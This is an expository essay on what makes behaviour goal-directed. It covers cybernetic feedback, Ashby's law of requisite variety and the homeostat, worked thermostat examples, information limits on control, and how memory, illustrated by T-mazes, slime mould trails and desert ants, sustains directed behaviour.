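# How memory, self-maintenance and control sustain goal-directed behaviour

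## What makes behaviour look directed at a future state

Behaviour is goal-directed when it tends to reach or keep a certain kind of state from many starting points and despite disturbances. A bacterium moves towards food whichever way it faces at the start. A homing missile turns when its target turns, and a person who finds one road closed takes another. Biologists, engineers and philosophers disagree, including among themselves, about whether a system needs anything more than this to have a goal.

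A goal lies in the future, but physical causes come before their effects. As Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021) explain in *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, this implies that a goal should have no influence on the present. Yet bacteria, people and organisations all behave as if some distant end state were steering them.

Behaviour can look directed at a future state that never occurs, which makes it harder to explain. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, point out that squirrels eat the vast majority of acorns, and that a lion misses its gazelle more often than not. An eaten acorn never becomes an oak, so even if causes could run backwards in time, there would be no later event to act as the cause.

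Teleology explains a thing or process by the end it serves. Some older forms treated that end as a cause or saw a plan in the course of evolution itself. In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh introduced the word "teleonomy" for a kind of end-directedness that biologists could study without these assumptions. *Goal attributions in biology* notes that the writers who adopted the word did not all define it the same way.

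### Starting points, disturbances and target sets

Dynamical systems theory can describe behaviour as directed at a future state without treating that state as a cause. A system is the part of the world being studied, and its environment is everything outside it that affects it. The state is a full description of both at one moment, and the trajectory is the path the state follows over time. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, towards which the dynamics carry the system from a surrounding region called the basin of attraction. The target set is the set of states that count as reaching or keeping the goal.

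Attractors are easily confused with target sets, but an attractor is a fact about how the system moves, while a target set is part of a hypothesis about what the movement is for, and that hypothesis may be wrong. A target set often covers a range of states. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* gives the example of human body temperature, which has to stay between roughly 35 and 40 degrees Celsius. The set can also move, as it does for a missile whose target set is "no distance from the aircraft", wherever the aircraft may be.

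In these terms, directedness is a relation between the present state and possible future ones. A system is directed at a target set G, relative to a range of starting states S, a range of disturbances D and a length of time T, if its trajectory enters G within T from every state in S and under every disturbance in D. If the goal is to maintain a state rather than reach one, the trajectory must stay in G or return within T whenever a disturbance pushes it out. Lions don't always catch their prey, so for them the definition has to replace "every" with a comparison, requiring that the lion end up with a gazelle far more often than it would by wandering about.

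The claim that a process is directed at a target set is empty unless it specifies the ranges of starting states and disturbances over which the process reaches that set. Suppose someone throws a stone into a field. If that throw is the only starting state, no disturbances are allowed, and the target set is the place where the stone lands, then the stone was directed at that place. Every process is goal-directed by this standard. But if a process must succeed from all starting states and against all disturbances, nothing qualifies, because some disturbance can stop any system, as boiling water stops the bacterium. The interesting claims use ranges between these extremes, and two people who argue about whether a system "has a goal" may simply have different ranges in mind.

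This relation holds because of the present state of the system and its surroundings, so it doesn't require the future to affect the present. Similarly, a wine glass sitting on a shelf is already such that it would break if it fell. We still need to explain how a system has to be built for the relation to hold, and whether the relation is enough for the system to have a goal.

### Signals from the goal

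Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, took up both questions during the Second World War. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the field's founding essay to an anti-aircraft predictor that the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build. The device was meant to use tracking data to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. It was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purpose in terms of systems that reduce the gap between the current state and a desired one.

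*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) is mostly a classification of behaviour, which it defines as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, and passive otherwise. Active behaviour is purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to some other object or event. By this definition, a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism behaves purposefully. A clock does not, because although its movement is orderly and someone designed it for a purpose, there is no final condition towards which it runs. A gun does not either, since one can shoot it at random.

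Unlike the gun, the torpedo has negative feedback, by which Rosenblueth and his co-authors mean that the margin of error between the object and its goal controls the object's behaviour. In their phrase "signals from the goal", the word "goal" could mean the ship, which exists now and gives off sound or heat, or the collision, which lies in the future and may never happen. Distinguishing the two removes much of the puzzle. The signals come from the ship, so each correction of the rudder has an ordinary cause a moment earlier, and the collision plays no part in causing it.

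The same explanation covers prediction. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be. The cat extrapolates that position from the mouse's path so far, so the cause is again in the past. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that people had rejected teleology chiefly because they had defined it to imply a cause later than its effect, and that they had discarded a useful notion of purpose along with the bad definition.

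Parts of their scheme are less convincing. They define purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, and they conceded that this is vague. They argued that human voluntary action nevertheless makes purpose a physiological fact. Someone who lifts a glass of water chooses to bring it to the mouth but does not choose which muscles to contract. That may be right about people, but it does little to show that a torpedo's behaviour is purposeful. The energy condition also excludes too much. Only active behaviour can be purposeful, and the essay classes a bird's soaring flight as passive because the energy stays outside the bird. But a bird can soar towards something. Busseniers and colleagues use sailing as their example of goal-directed behaviour because a boat can use the wind to travel against it, whereas a leaf goes wherever the wind blows.

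The essay also describes a machine that never reaches its goal. It steers towards a moving light, overshoots, receives a stronger signal from the other side and overshoots further, swinging more and more widely until it misses. Rosenblueth and his co-authors saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands shake more violently as they bring a glass to their mouth. They describe hitting the light as the machine's purpose, and most readers would agree. But the machine's path heads for the light less and less, so if it has a goal, something other than success must determine what that goal is.

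### Persistence, plasticity and attractors

Later philosophers wanted marks of directedness that an observer could check without examining the system's internal workings. The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel settled on two, plasticity and persistence. Behaviour is plastic if the system can reach the target set from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if the system returns to a course towards the target set after a disturbance. Of the ranges above, plasticity concerns how wide S is, and persistence concerns how wide D is.

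Nagel's standard example was the water in mammalian blood, which Bedau retells in simplified form in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. The concentration stays near 90 per cent because the kidneys remove water faster after a long drink and more slowly after heavy sweating, while the muscles change the rate at which they release water into the blood. The concentration returns to its usual value from above or below after many kinds of disturbance.

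The Nature Institute's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* lists a different sign of goal-directedness: action normally stops once the organism has reached the goal. This fits hunting or nest building but not the kidneys, which work continuously, so persistence and plasticity apply to more cases.

To explain what produces the two marks, McShea (2012) argues in *Upper-directed systems* that seemingly goal-directed systems share one organisation, in which a smaller thing moves inside a larger structure that directs it. McShea and Babcock later call this structure a "field", using the word broadly to include both the chemical gradient around a bacterium and the sound that spreads out from a ship. A field covers a wide area, so it can guide the thing inside it from many starting points and guide it back after it is knocked off course. McShea (2016) adds in *Freedom and purpose in biology* that the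 thing must be partly free of the field. If a torpedo runs straight to its ship, it never has to correct its course, so an observer of that one run would see no persistence.

Babcock and McShea say that the guidance always comes from outside, since nothing inside the bacterium contains information about where the food is more concentrated. This is a useful reminder that directedness involves the surroundings, but it seems one-sided as a claim about where the direction comes from, because the same gradient does not guide a dead bacterium. They grant that the internal machinery is crucial, so it seems to matter little whether one calls the machinery or the gradient the guide.

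Heylighen, in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, derives both plasticity and persistence from a system's dynamics. He interprets a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor, which lasts only while energy or matter flows through the system. Plasticity follows because every trajectory that begins in the attractor's basin ends in the attractor. Persistence follows because a disturbance doesn't change where the system ends up as long as its state stays inside the basin. The account doesn't require a designer, conscious intention or backward causation. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, use a recent variant in which goals are transient attractors that depend on the organism maintaining itself, which fits the fact that an animal's goals come and go.

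The overshooting machine is a difficult case for Heylighen's account, which treats a system's goal as its attractor. The machine's dynamics carry it away from the light in ever wider swings, so on this account the light is not its goal. An attractor describes where a system goes, but a goal can also be somewhere the system was meant to go and didn't, and the dynamics alone don't determine where it was meant to go.

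### A marble in a bowl

A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom from every side, and it comes back when someone pushes it. Suppose the bowl contains syrup, so that the marble moves back at a speed proportional to its distance *x* from the bottom: d*x*/d*t* = −*kx*. If it starts at distance *x*₀, its distance after time *t* is *x*₀e^(−*kt*), and it comes within ε of the bottom after time ln(*x*₀/ε)/*k*. Suppose the rim is 10 centimetres from the bottom, *k* is one per second, and the target set is everything within a millimetre of the bottom. The marble then reaches the target set from any point inside the rim in at most ln 100 seconds, or about 4.6. If a push leaves it inside the rim, it returns within another 4.6 seconds.

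Given a target set, a time limit, and a range of starting points and disturbances, the marble counts as plastic and persistent. Yet hardly anyone thinks that it wants to be at the bottom of the bowl or has that as a goal in any sense. Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem. One could accept the result and call the marble goal-directed, but Nagel saw that the term would then apply to "well nigh all processes" and would no longer mark any difference. A lack of human interest in where the marble ends up doesn't explain why it lacks a goal. People can care a great deal about a marble without giving it a goal, and undiscovered organisms presumably have goals that interest nobody.

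Nagel's own remedy was to require that the variables governing the behaviour be independent, meaning that, within limits, the value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. Whether this excludes the marble depends on which variables he meant, and Bedau works through the possibilities.

If a goal-directed system only has to be governed by at least two independent variables, an ideal marble in a bowl is excluded but real marbles are not. Waves rocking a bowl afloat on a pond add a second independent variable, as does making the marble from something that melts. A pendulum on a rubber band that stretches with the temperature also meets the condition, though it is no more goal-directed than a pendulum on a string. Requiring two independent restoring forces, as there are with kidneys and muscles, would still include a steel pendulum bob above a magnet, which is subject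 to both gravity and magnetism. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated as well would exclude the kidneys and muscles, because each responds only to the water in the blood.

On another reading, the forces that deflect the system must be independent of the forces that restore it. The marble fails this test because the slope it climbs determines the pull that brings it back. Healthy kidneys also fail, because their function is to match each disturbance with an equal correction. Nagel therefore made an exception for any balance that the system itself brings about. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning weighted arms that regulates the speed of a steam engine. When the governor is disconnected from the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, so the linkage, rather than a law of nature, is what matches them. Bedau replies that shattering the bowl would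 also make the marble's forces independent.

This last reply is weaker than the others. An engine and its governor both keep running after they are separated, and one can still measure the engine's speed and the governor's spread, whereas a shattered bowl leaves no restoring part behind. One could therefore require that the link between the correcting part and the corrected part can be cut while both still work. This is close to what engineers mean by a controller, and it excludes the marble. But two pendulum clocks on one beam also meet the requirement, because they can pull each other into step and they keep ticking when hung in separate rooms. Few people would say that the pair had the goal of keeping time together.

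Energy provides another way to exclude the marble. According to Principia Cybernetica Web, a stable system returns to its equilibrium without doing any work, whereas a goal-directed system must actively intervene to hold a state that would not otherwise be an equilibrium. Heylighen's definition includes "far from equilibrium" for this reason, and unlike the energy condition of 1943, this requirement does not exclude soaring birds. But it admits many other things, such as the whirlpool over a bathtub drain, which exists only while water flows through it, and a candle flame, which exists only while wax and air last. Ernst Mayr, an evolutionary biologist, instead required that a built-in program control the process, which excludes falling rocks. This criterion works for organisms with DNA and for computers, but it is far from obvious what the program in a Watt governor would be.

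Bedau argues that the marble's behaviour is not goal-directed because it is of no value to anything. He imagines an animal whose organ of balance is a marble-like body in a bowl-like cavity. The marble moves exactly as before, but its movement now benefits the animal, and it is part of a goal-directed system. If he is right, dynamics alone cannot distinguish goals from mere equilibria, however precisely they are described. He treats value as necessary but not sufficient for goal-directedness, and he leaves open what makes something good for an organism, except to suggest that plants and animals, unlike whirlpools, can be better or worse off.

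His case rests on a firm intuition that a kidney is goal-directed and a marble in a bowl is not. Someone who thinks directedness comes in degrees can resist this argument and rank the marble low, because it has only one way of returning to the bottom and returns only if it stays within the rim. The marks are then a useful measure of how directed behaviour is, but they leave open whose goal it is.

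### A cat at an empty mousehole

The marble shows persistence and plasticity without a goal. The philosopher Israel Scheffler describes the reverse case. A cat crouches in front of a mousehole, but no mouse comes out, perhaps because there is none inside. The cat is surely after a mouse, yet there may be no mouse to send it signals, and there is no pursuit or success to observe. The crouch would look the same if the cat were waiting for a bird.

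Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, examines the obvious repair, which is to ask what would happen in other circumstances. The cat's goal is a mouse if the cat would chase and catch a mouse that appeared. Tugby observes that philosophers later tried to analyse dispositions such as fragility in the same way (a thing is fragile if it would break when struck) and met a series of counterexamples, each of which has a counterpart for goals. Critics of Nagel had published some of these counterparts a decade or more before the counterexamples about dispositions.

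Some conditions remove the disposition at the moment of the test. If a device cuts the power to a live wire whenever a conductor touches it, no current will flow. Similarly, the cat waiting for a mouse would forget it if its owner produced some salmon just as the mouse appeared. David Lewis proposed holding the thing's relevant inner properties fixed during the test, which deals with the salmon but not with outside interference. Boron rods stop the chain reaction in a pile of uranium without changing the uranium itself, and strange shadows might make a hawk miss every time without changing what it hunts. A thing can also pass the test without having the disposition. A foam dish is not fragile, but it would end up in pieces if striking it made a noise that drove a bystander to tear it apart. Similarly, the crouching cat would go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, though it was not waiting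 for cream.

The natural qualification, "unless some obstacle intervenes", is hard to spell out. If an obstacle is whatever prevents success, the analysis means only that the cat would catch the mouse unless it didn't. The alternative is to list every obstacle, but the list would never end.

One can still list some of the conditions, and a stated range of disturbances is such a list. For example, it might specify a quiet kitchen, no salmon and a mouse of ordinary speed. The claim that the cat would catch the mouse under those conditions is not trivial, because it could be false. But it is more modest than the everyday claim, because it covers only the listed conditions. A second list that includes cream on the floor would make the same cat directed at cream, so what the cat would do does not identify the mouse as the thing it is waiting for.

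Tugby suggests treating goal-directedness as a real property of certain complex systems, a power directed towards an outcome whether or not that outcome occurs. He takes the problem with counterfactual analyses as a reason to adopt this view, not as proof that no such analysis could work. On his view, what the cat would do follows from its goal, whereas the failed analyses tried to derive the goal from what the cat would do. This accounts well for cases where the cat fails, but it gives no way to find out which power a crouching cat has. Tugby also accepts that if the threshold for persistence and plasticity is low enough, most powers, perhaps all, would count as goal-directed, and the marble would then count too.

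Other philosophers have held that a goal-directed system represents its goal internally. Tugby objects that very simple systems can hardly do so in a literal sense. The cat may need only something weaker than an internal representation. If it saw a mouse run into the hole five minutes ago, it is now in a different state from a cat that saw nothing, and that difference can keep it at the hole while no signal arrives.

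Three capacities may sustain directed behaviour. In feedback control, a system acts on the measured difference between its present state and a target, which can bring it back on course after a disturbance. Memory is a present state that carries a trace of the past and makes later behaviour depend on that trace, which can keep a system on course while the goal object is out of sight. In self-maintenance, a system helps produce the conditions it needs to go on existing, which might explain why outcomes can be good or bad for the system itself but not for a marble.

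## How control corrects deviations from a target

A heater on a fixed setting gives out the same heat whatever the temperature of the room. This is open-loop control, in which the action does not depend on the present state of the system being controlled. With a thermostat, the heater's output depends on how far the room is from a target temperature. This is feedback control, also called closed-loop control.

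### A heated room

Suppose an unheated room cools at a rate, in degrees per hour, equal to a tenth of the difference between the inside and outside temperatures. At 20 degrees inside and 0 outside, the room loses 2 degrees an hour, so a heater that always adds 2 degrees an hour keeps it at 20. If the outside temperature drops to −10, the same heater can keep the room at only 10.

Now let the heater add 0.9 per hour times the gap between the room and a 20-degree target. If *T* is the temperature inside and *T*ₒ the temperature outside, then

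d*T*/d*t* = 0.1(*T*ₒ − *T*) + 0.9(20 − *T*).

The room settles where the two terms cancel, at *T* = 18 + 0.1*T*ₒ. That is 18 degrees when it is 0 outside, and 17 when it is −10. A ten-degree drop outside therefore lowers the room temperature by one degree, compared with ten degrees with the fixed heater. The room also recovers faster after someone opens a window. The deviation shrinks to 37 per cent of its size in one hour with feedback, and in ten hours with the fixed heater.

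The room never reaches 20 degrees, because the heater runs only while there is a gap, and without heat the room cools. It settles at 18 degrees, where it loses 1.8 degrees an hour and the heater adds the same amount (0.9 × 2). A stronger response narrows the gap. With 9.9 in place of 0.9, the room settles at 19.8 degrees when it is 0 outside. No finite strength closes the gap completely, and in a real room, where heat takes time to reach the thermometer, a very strong response can overshoot, as the light-seeking machine of 1943 did.

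The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby thought that any regulator that responds only to errors has to let small ones happen in order to prevent large ones. His example in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) is a water bath with a thermostat. If a person walks over with a cold flask and puts it in the bath, the thermostat cannot respond until the water starts to cool. If it held the water at a perfectly constant temperature, it would get no information about the flask at all. The better such a regulator works, the less information it gets about the disturbances it has to correct.

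Ashby's proof assumes that the regulator's response depends only on the present outcome. A regulator whose response also depends on past outcomes can do better.

### Adding up the error

Let *z* be the accumulated error, measured in degree-hours, so that one hour at one degree below the target adds one to *z*, and time spent above the target subtracts from it. Let the heater add a further 0.2 degrees an hour for each degree-hour:

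d*z*/d*t* = 20 − *T*

d*T*/d*t* = 0.1(*T*ₒ − *T*) + 0.9(20 − *T*) + 0.2*z*.

Engineers call the new term integral control. The system can settle only when *z* stops changing, which happens only when the room is at 20. With 0 degrees outside, it settles with *z* at 10, and the heater supplies the 2 degrees an hour that the room loses. If the temperature outside then drops suddenly to −10, the room cools to about 19.2 over the next two hours and climbs back to 20. The dip adds 5 degree-hours to *z*, so the heater now supplies the 3 degrees an hour that the room loses in the colder weather.

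The thermometer shows 20 and the error is zero both before the cold weather and after the recovery, but the heater adds 2 degrees an hour before and 3 after. The difference comes from the stored quantity *z*, which is a very small memory. In this example, even exact correction of a constant disturbance uses some information about the past.

An engineer could avoid storing the accumulated error by putting a second thermometer outdoors and having the heater replace the predicted heat loss before the room cools. Ashby's example of this strategy is a mouse that reacts to the threat of a cat rather than to an injury, reaching its hole before the claws strike. But the outdoor thermometer works only if the engineer knows how fast the room loses heat, and it doesn't compensate for an open window. Using the accumulated error corrects for both a wrong estimate of heat loss and an open window, without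 anyone having to identify the cause.

Integral control removes the gap between a room's temperature and its target only for disturbances that stay constant. If the temperature outside fell by one degree every hour, the room would stay half a degree below its target for as long as the fall continued. The internal model principle relates the kind of disturbance to what the controller has to contain. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) restates this principle for a broad class of systems. Bacteria that follow a chemical gradient also use a form of integral control.

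### Requisite variety

A regulator needs enough different actions as well as information. Stored quantities don't help if the heater cannot produce 3 degrees an hour. Ashby's law of requisite variety gives the minimum number of actions, where "variety" means the number of distinct possibilities.

He presents regulation as a game played on a table of outcomes. A disturbance picks a row, and the regulator, which has information about the row, picks a column. The cell where they meet gives the outcome. The law assumes that the regulator makes exactly one response to each disturbance and that no outcome appears twice in the same column. A regulator that always made the same response would therefore get a different outcome for every disturbance.

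Suppose there are eight disturbances and four responses. Each outcome appears at most once in each of the four response columns, so it can result from at most four of the eight disturbances. This leaves the regulator with at least two outcomes. In general, *r* disturbances and *c* responses leave at least *r*/*c* outcomes, so only variety in the regulator's responses can reduce the variety in the outcomes. In logarithms to base 2, the disturbances in this example have 3 bits of variety and the responses have 2, which leaves at least 1 bit in the outcomes.

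The law limits how few different outcomes a regulator can achieve, but it doesn't measure how good those outcomes are, so a regulator can reach the minimum and still regulate badly. Suppose the weather would leave a room anywhere from 0 to 7 whole degrees too cold, and the heater has four settings. If the settings add 0, 2, 4 or 6 degrees, the room can always be kept on target or one degree below. If they add 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees, the regulator can still keep to two outcomes, but these are "on target" and "four degrees too cold". Using full heat on the coldest days would be better, even though it allows five outcomes, because the room would often be closer to the target and never more than four degrees too cold.

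Ashby says that the law does not depend on experiment, because it is a fact about how a table can be arranged. Experience can settle whether a particular system meets the law's assumptions. Often it doesn't, because something passive absorbs part of the disturbance, as a tortoise's shell does with many different blows. Ashby allows for this by letting each outcome appear up to *k* times in a column, which lowers the minimum number of outcomes to *r*/(*kc*). If the walls of the room are thick enough to reduce the eight kinds of weather to four distinct effects, with two kinds to each effect, four responses may be enough to keep a single outcome. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls this buffering and subtracts it as a separate term.

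Ashby was less careful when he applied the law to politics. He concluded that Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power", although he added that the claim was open to test. But one order can make thousands of people act alike when they would otherwise have acted differently. The same outcome then appears many times in a column, so the strict form of the law does not apply.

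### What a measurement can add

Having four responses doesn't help a regulator that chooses among them at random. Ashby also proved the law in terms of entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and eight equally likely states have 3. In this version, a response reduces uncertainty about the outcome only through the information it carries about the disturbance, so responses that vary for unrelated reasons don't help.

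In 2000 Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, derived a related limit on feedback. Let *X* be the state of a system before the controller acts, and *C* the state of the controller, which selects the action. Then

Δ*H*(closed) ≤ Δ*H*(open) + *I*(*X*; *C*).

The left side is the entropy that a feedback controller removes from the system. Δ*H*(open) is the most entropy that the same set of actions could remove without any measurement. *I*(*X*; *C*) is the mutual information between system and controller, the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Each bit the controller gathers therefore lets it remove at most one extra bit of entropy beyond the open-loop maximum.

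Their simplest example can be restated with a coin that lies on a table and is equally likely to show heads or tails. The controller can turn it over or leave it alone. Without a measurement, neither action reduces the uncertainty, which stays at 1 bit. With a perfect sensor, the controller turns the coin over only when it shows tails, so it always ends up heads. The controller has gained 1 bit of information and removed 1 bit of uncertainty. If the sensor is wrong 11 per cent of the time, it supplies about half a bit. The coin then ends up heads 89 per cent of the time, and the controller has again removed exactly as many bits of uncertainty as the sensor supplied of information.

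The open-loop term covers actions that need no sensor, such as a device pressing every coin heads-up. It also covers the marble in the bowl, since nothing measures where the marble is. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2004) specifies that this term is the maximum over all possible initial distributions of the state. The maximum has to cover more than the system's actual distribution because a measurement narrows the possibilities, and a fixed action may work better on the narrower range.

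A chaotic system generates uncertainty by itself because small differences between its states grow at every step. A controller therefore has to keep measuring the system just to stop the uncertainty from rising. Touchette and Lloyd simulated a chaotic equation with a controller that made small adjustments whenever the state came near a chosen point. They switched the controller on at step 50, and it held the state near that point until step 150. When they switched it off, the measurements stopped and the irregular swings returned at once.

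The bound concerns only the limiting of entropy, which Touchette and Lloyd describe as a prerequisite of control and not the whole of it. A room that is certain to be at 5 degrees has no entropy but is still too cold. The bound also covers only a single action. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the version for several steps very weak, because it guarantees only that some strategy obeys it and because it leaves out correlations between earlier measurements and the present action. The thermostat with an accumulated error relies on those correlations.

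### The homeostat

So far the rule that links error to action has been fixed. If someone connects the heater backwards, so that it cools the room when it should warm it, a thermostat following the same rule will drive the temperature away from 20. Living things often cope with such reversals. Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, gives the example of a student at a microscope, who must push the slide to the right to bring in an object that appears too far to the right. The student is clumsy at first but manages it after a few days, though no inborn mechanism could have prepared the student for the reversal.

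Ashby built the homeostat to show how a machine could do something similar. He first mentioned it in his notebooks in November 1946. *The Thinking Machine* (Haug, 2016) describes it as a bulky device made from military surplus parts, with four identical units. A metal vane on top of each unit swung in a trough of water. A vane in the middle of its trough produced no output, but anywhere else it sent a current to the other units and moved their vanes. Each unit also fed current back to its own vane. When someone pushed one vane, all four began to move.

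The positions of the vanes represented what Ashby called essential variables, the quantities that an organism must keep within limits to stay alive, such as body temperature. As long as the vanes were within limits, the feedback settings stayed the same. When the vanes went outside those limits, a relay moved a switch to new settings, which Ashby had taken from a published table of random numbers. The switch kept moving until it reached settings that brought the vanes back within limits and kept them there. Ashby called this ability to find a new stable arrangement ultrastability.

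Ashby preferred to call the process "hunt and stick" rather than "trial and error", because the attempts must continue until one succeeds and then stop. A golfer uses the same method when he wanders about until he comes across his lost ball. The mechanism requires only that every unsatisfactory state leads to a change and that satisfactory states do not. To an observer who cannot see the table of random numbers, however, the homeostat appears to search for a goal and to keep it once found.

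In the heated room, this second loop can compensate for a wiring fault. Suppose that the heater's wires are the wrong way round, it is 0 degrees outside, and a switch replaces the 0.9 with a random number, positive or negative, whenever the room stays outside the range from 15 to 25 degrees. Any number of −0.3 or lower cancels the fault and holds the room within the range, so the switch stops when it reaches one. If an electrician then corrects the wiring, that setting drives the room out of the range and the search begins again. Because the second loop can change the rule for setting the heater's output, which a thermostat alone keeps fixed, the system can also withstand some changes in its own connections.

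Wiener called ultrastability "one of the great philosophical contributions of the present day". The homeostat showed that behaviour can become adapted to its circumstances without a designer working out the right settings. Ashby also treated its return to equilibrium as equivalent to learning in a brain, which is harder to accept because the homeostat keeps only its present setting. If old conditions return, it has to search again, whereas a student who has learned to move slides under a microscope, which reverses the image, can still move ordinary objects in the ordinary way.

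Random search also slows as the number of settings grows. If ten settings each have an even chance of being right, a machine that redraws all ten together until they are all right needs 1,024 attempts on average. If each can settle separately, about twenty draws are enough. Ashby recognised the problem and argued that ultrastability is inadequate in systems without part-functions, his term for variables that stay constant for stretches of time, which allow one part to adapt without upsetting the others. Even a short search is risky, because the essential variables are outside their limits during it and an organism may not survive many failures.

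### What control leaves open

If someone turns a thermostat's dial from 20 to 25, the thermostat will correct deviations from 25 just as persistently, because nothing in the mechanism favours either target. Ashby assumes throughout *An Introduction to Cybernetics* that outside considerations have already fixed the goal, and he shows that whoever sets a perfect regulator's target has complete control over the outcome. The homeostat's goal also came from outside, because its builder chose which variables were essential and what their limits were. In organisms, Ashby argues, natural selection set the targets, because lineages whose regulators kept the wrong variables steady died out. That may explain why a fish has to stay wet and a cat has to stay dry, but it does not settle whether a thermostat, or even the fish, has a goal of its own.

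Control theory also assumes a working controller. The homeostat can recover from a reversed connection between its units, but not from a burnt-out relay, because the relay starts the search. A third loop could monitor the relay, but that loop could also fail. In practice, a person replaces the relay and supplies the electricity. A cell has nobody to do this, so it must make and repair the parts it uses to regulate itself.

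Sensing raises a different problem, because a controller responds to its reading rather than to the actual state. If the thermometer reads one degree too high, integral control will bring the reading to exactly 20 and hold the room at 19 indefinitely. When the sensor's error is random noise, the controller should subtract less than the full reading. Touchette and Lloyd analyse a controller that measures a deviation and subtracts the reading from the state. If the sensor noise has the same variance as the deviation, subtracting the full reading replaces the deviation with an equal amount of noise. Subtracting half the reading halves the variance, which is the largest reduction the bound allows.

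Ashby mentions a railway signalman who knows there is fog but not where his trains are. Feedback alone gives him nothing to act on until a train comes into view. He can still estimate where the trains are from where he last saw them and how fast they were going.

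## What memory adds to control

In fog, a signalman sees the same thing whether a train entered his section two minutes ago or the line has been empty all morning. He should hold the next train in the first case and let it through in the second, so he can't choose correctly based only on what he sees.

A controller needs memory when two histories lead to the same current observation but require different actions. Without memory, the current observation alone determines its action, or the probability of each action, so its response is the same after both histories. Any change that makes it more likely to act correctly after one history therefore makes it more likely to act wrongly after the other.

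### A signal at the entrance

Suppose an agent gets one try at finding food placed in one arm of a T-shaped maze. A light at the entrance shines on the left or the right, with equal probability, to show which arm holds the food. By the time the agent reaches the junction, the light is out of sight, and the junction looks the same whichever arm holds the food.

An agent without memory turns left at the junction with some fixed probability *p*. If the food is equally likely to be on either side, the agent finds it with probability ½*p* + ½(1 − *p*) = ½, whatever the value of *p*. An agent that stores one bit when it sees the light, and turns accordingly, succeeds 100 per cent of the time. If the stored bit flips on one trip in ten, the rate falls to 90 per cent. With four arms and four lights, one bit narrows the choice to two arms and gives a 50 per cent success rate, so the agent needs two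 bits to be right every time.

The agent gets the information before it can use it, and memory carries it across the gap.

Whether a task needs memory depends on the agent's sensors and surroundings as well as the goal. An agent that could see the light from the junction, or smell the food, would not need the stored bit. If the food were on the left nine times out of ten, an agent that always turned left would succeed 90 per cent of the time, so memory would add little.

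The agent's position in the corridor can hold the bit, so the agent doesn't need a dedicated internal store. Suppose the corridor is wide and the agent can feel a wall on either side of it. When it sees the light, it walks to the wall on that side, then moves forward, keeping that wall on the same side. The left wall leads round the corner into the left arm, and the right wall into the right arm. The agent always finds the food, even though each step depends only on what it senses at that moment and nothing inside it changes.

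This is consistent with the condition for needing memory, because the two histories now produce different observations at the junction. After one, the agent feels a wall on its left, and after the other, on its right. If someone moves the agent to the middle of the corridor, the agent loses the bit, just as it would if someone erased an internal store.

### A trail of slime

Many organisms leave the trace in their surroundings, as a language-model agent does when it saves notes to a file. The Conversation's *The brainless slime mould that remembers where it's been* gives the example of honeybees, which chemically mark a flower after draining its nectar and avoid it until the nectar returns. Wolves urinate on places where they have dug up stored food, which saves them from searching there again.

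External memory can help with a problem that simple feedback control can't solve. Suppose a robot follows a signal that gets stronger towards its target, but a U-shaped barrier is in the way, with its open side facing the robot. The robot moves into the closed end and stays there, because every way out first leads away from the target. After an hour it should do something else, but its sensors still give it the same signal as when it arrived.

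In *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial "memory" to navigate in complex environments*, Reid, Latty and colleagues (2012) studied *Physarum polycephalum*, a single-celled slime mould with many nuclei and no nervous system. It leaves a mat of nonliving slime behind it as it crawls. The experimenters first placed moulds in a Y-shaped maze with the same food at the end of each arm and slime in only one arm. Of 40 moulds, 39 took the clean arm. When both arms contained slime, the moulds crossed it and showed no preference for either side.

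In the main experiment, a U-shaped barrier stood between each mould and a well of sugar solution. The sugar spread through the agar under the barrier and attracted the mould. The agar was clean in 24 dishes. In another 24, other moulds had already coated it with slime, which masked any trail the new mould left. Within 120 hours, 96 per cent of the moulds on clean agar reached the sugar, compared with 33 per cent on coated agar. Those on coated agar also spent almost ten times as long moving over ground they had already crossed.

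The best explanation of the difference is that the coating masked the trail, rather than slowing the moulds down or keeping them from sensing the sugar. Their average speed was about the same on both surfaces, and when Reid and colleagues took the barrier away, the coating made no significant difference to how long the moulds took to reach the sugar.

The slime in the Y-maze came from a separate culture of the same stock, so a mould avoids slime even if another mould made it. The trail shows only that some mould has been there, which is enough when there is only one mould in the dish. The trail also isn't necessary for escape. Eight moulds reached the sugar from the coated agar, presumably because a mould that wanders for long enough sometimes gets out by chance.

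### Inputs, targets and progress

A system may keep a trace of past inputs, a record of its target or a record of its progress. The bit in the T-maze and the accumulated error in the heated room are traces of past inputs. The position of a thermostat's dial records the target.

The desert ant *Cataglyphis* keeps a record of its progress. Reid and colleagues describe how it counts its steps on the way out from the nest, tracks the angles it turns and combines them into a vector that leads it home by the shortest path. If it has gone 30 metres east and 40 metres north by a winding route, the vector points 30 metres west and 40 metres south, a straight-line distance of 50 metres. Bare sand could look the same on either side of the nest, so without this record the ant would have no way to choose a direction.

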